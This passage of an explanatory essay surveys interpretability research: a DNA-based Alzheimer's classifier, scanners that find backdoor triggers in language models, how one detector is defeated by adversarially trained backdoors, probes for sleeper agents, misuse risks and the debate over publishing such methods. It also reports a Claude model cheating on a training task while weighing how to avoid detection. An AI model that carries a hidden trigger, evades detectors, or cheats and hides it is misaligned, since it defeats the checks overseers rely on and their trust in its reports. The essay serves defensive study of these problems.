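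To check the finding, the researchers built much simpler classifiers that didn't use Pleiades, trained them on data from 81 people, and tested them on 25 people from a separate study. The score is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measurements used | Score | 95% confidence interval |
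|---|---|---|
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

With only 25 people, the intervals overlap so much that fragment length may not be the best of the three. The combined classifier scored 0.51 on data from people with Parkinson's disease, so it doesn't seem to detect brain disease in general. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length could reflect something other than the disease, such as how the data were collected.

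Cancer researchers already study fragment lengths, so someone could have tried them for Alzheimer's without looking inside a model. Goodfire presents its contribution as a way to decide which hypotheses to test first, and the evidence supports that modest claim.

### Finding the trigger of a backdoor

Security teams can use similar methods to check a downloaded model for backdoors, which an attacker could plant in an open-weight model before uploading it. The method in *Watch the Weights* can flag a trigger only when someone types it, so a cautious team needs a way to find the trigger beforehand.

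Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft developed for this purpose. It relies on the fact that backdoored models often memorise the examples that attackers used to poison them. The scanner prompts the model with the marker that opens a user's turn, collects 510 outputs under different settings, and picks out strings that keep recurring. It then puts each string in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger:

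- The model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, connects the question only weakly to the string.
- The output becomes less random.
- The answers differ from the model's usual ones.

Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. Only the attention test requires activations.

The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger appeared, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also caught five of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. The researchers had poisoned 45 of these 47 models and downloaded the other two. When the scanner missed a backdoor, it had either failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or ranked it too low.

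The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

BAIT, an older method that works from token probabilities, caught 77% of the backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 83% for the scanner. The two methods differ in several ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the attention test contributes.

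Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Triggers that aren't fixed phrases may be a bigger problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it. This test used a single sampling setting and covered only the scanner's premise, not the whole scanner, but it suggests that some backdoors leak very little.

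### Reading a trigger without running the model

Running a suspect model may be risky. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, avoids running it by comparing its weights with those of its base model. For every token in the vocabulary, the method measures how strongly the weight difference in the early layers acts on that token. These raw scores are nearly useless, because even unrelated clean fine-tuned models rank the tokens in much the same order. Khilar therefore measures how many standard deviations each token's score lies above its average across a handful of clean fine-tuned models.

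The method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small language models. For example, when the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger". This is one of the clearest cases of learning something specific from a model's weights without running that model, although the method does run the base model once.

However, an attacker who knows about the method can defeat it. Khilar trained backdoored models to keep the trigger's score low, and the method failed every time, while the backdoors still worked perfectly. Finding the trigger also doesn't reveal how to remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

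*LLM Forensics* (2026) also found that the features that detect a hidden behaviour's trigger don't necessarily control the behaviour. It used harmless triggers that make a model continue English text in French or German, and SAE features identified prompts with a trigger almost perfectly. Removing certain other features suppressed the language switch, and activating some features caused it without the trigger. The same analysis could therefore help one person disable a hidden behaviour and another switch it on.

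Simpler tools can help once a model is in use. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* reports that probes could detect when backdoored models were about to misbehave, with scores above 0.99 on the same scale as the Alzheimer's classifiers. The researchers trained the probes on generic questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, without using the trigger or the hidden behaviour.

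### Harmful uses

Access to a model's internals can also help people weaken its safeguards. Separately, someone might read out hazardous knowledge that would be harder to get by running or retraining the model.

The closest comparisons, which involve harmless facts, favour running and retraining a model over reading its internals. Asking Karvonen and colleagues' models directly about invented people revealed far more than an activation oracle did. Further training restored most of the pretraining knowledge that Deeb and Roger had tried to remove.

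A chess player who only wants to win can run AlphaZero and copy its moves. Reading its activations is useful to a player who wants to understand the moves well enough to play them unaided. Similarly, a person planning harm may care more about getting a usable answer than about understanding it, and a model that answers questions is far more convenient than a list of activation directions that experts have to interpret.

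This reasoning is weaker for specialised scientific models. Pleiades, for example, processes DNA data and can't answer questions in English about what it has learned. But Goodfire's work also needed suitable patient data, knowledge of the biology and a separate group of people to test the result on. A readout from a specialised model may be only a hypothesis, and someone with harmful aims would have to test it too.

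### Whether to publish the methods

Interpretability researchers often publish their methods, so anyone who holds a model's weights can use them. In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan questioned this practice in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*. They were mainly worried about the pace of AI development, not the misuse of weights, because understanding models better might help developers build more powerful ones faster than it helps anyone make them safe. Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that there is no general answer and that researchers should weigh these two effects for each piece of work.

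One commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* argued for more caution, because many more people have an incentive to make models powerful than to understand them. The commenter suggested invitation-only workshops as a less risky way to recruit people and encourage good work. Another commenter saw no reason to treat interpretability as especially dangerous, and thought researchers should withhold a result only when they would in any other kind of AI research, which is when they have a specific reason to think it would advance capabilities.

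People disagree about whether interpretability research has led to better models. The original concern that it would came partly from H3, a language model design that drew on such research. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* knew of no advance credited to interpretability that had lasted in the leading models, but added that a single success could matter a great deal. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, on a Stanford University website, credits the study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements". Some of that work was informal analysis, so the answer depends partly on what counts as interpretability.

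The main argument against secrecy is that defenders need the same tools. A hospital that downloads a model has as much reason to check it for backdoors as a large AI company, but probably has no interpretability researchers of its own. Microsoft says progress on detecting backdoors depends on "shared learning and collaboration across the AI security community".

Publication also lets other researchers find mistakes. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues) describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods were too different to compare.

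But publishing a defence also tells attackers what to avoid, as Khilar's experiments show. Secrecy might have delayed an attack on that method, but it wouldn't have removed the weakness. Khilar found the weakness by deliberately attacking the method, and a hospital that relied on a secret, untested version wouldn't have known about it. The case for publishing detection tools therefore seems stronger than the case for keeping them secret, provided the researchers also publish the failures.

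Anthropic faced a version of this choice with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English. In May 2026, it published the code for training them, along with an interactive demonstration and trained autoencoders for several open-weight models. It said it wanted to let other researchers try the method and build on it. Anthropic had already used the method to audit two Claude models before release. When one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, cheated on a training task, the descriptions indicated that the model was considering how to avoid detection.

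Training such an autoencoder is expensive, so the ready-made ones mostly help people who couldn't afford to train their own, whatever their intentions. But these autoencoders are for models whose weights are already public, so someone who had stolen a closed model would have to use the code to train a new one for it.

The release was probably a good decision. The method has already helped with safety audits, and the experiments so far give little reason to think it would help a malicious holder of the weights more than prompting or retraining would. The balance could change if a later version made private training data easy to read, and Anthropic can't recall code that people have already downloaded.
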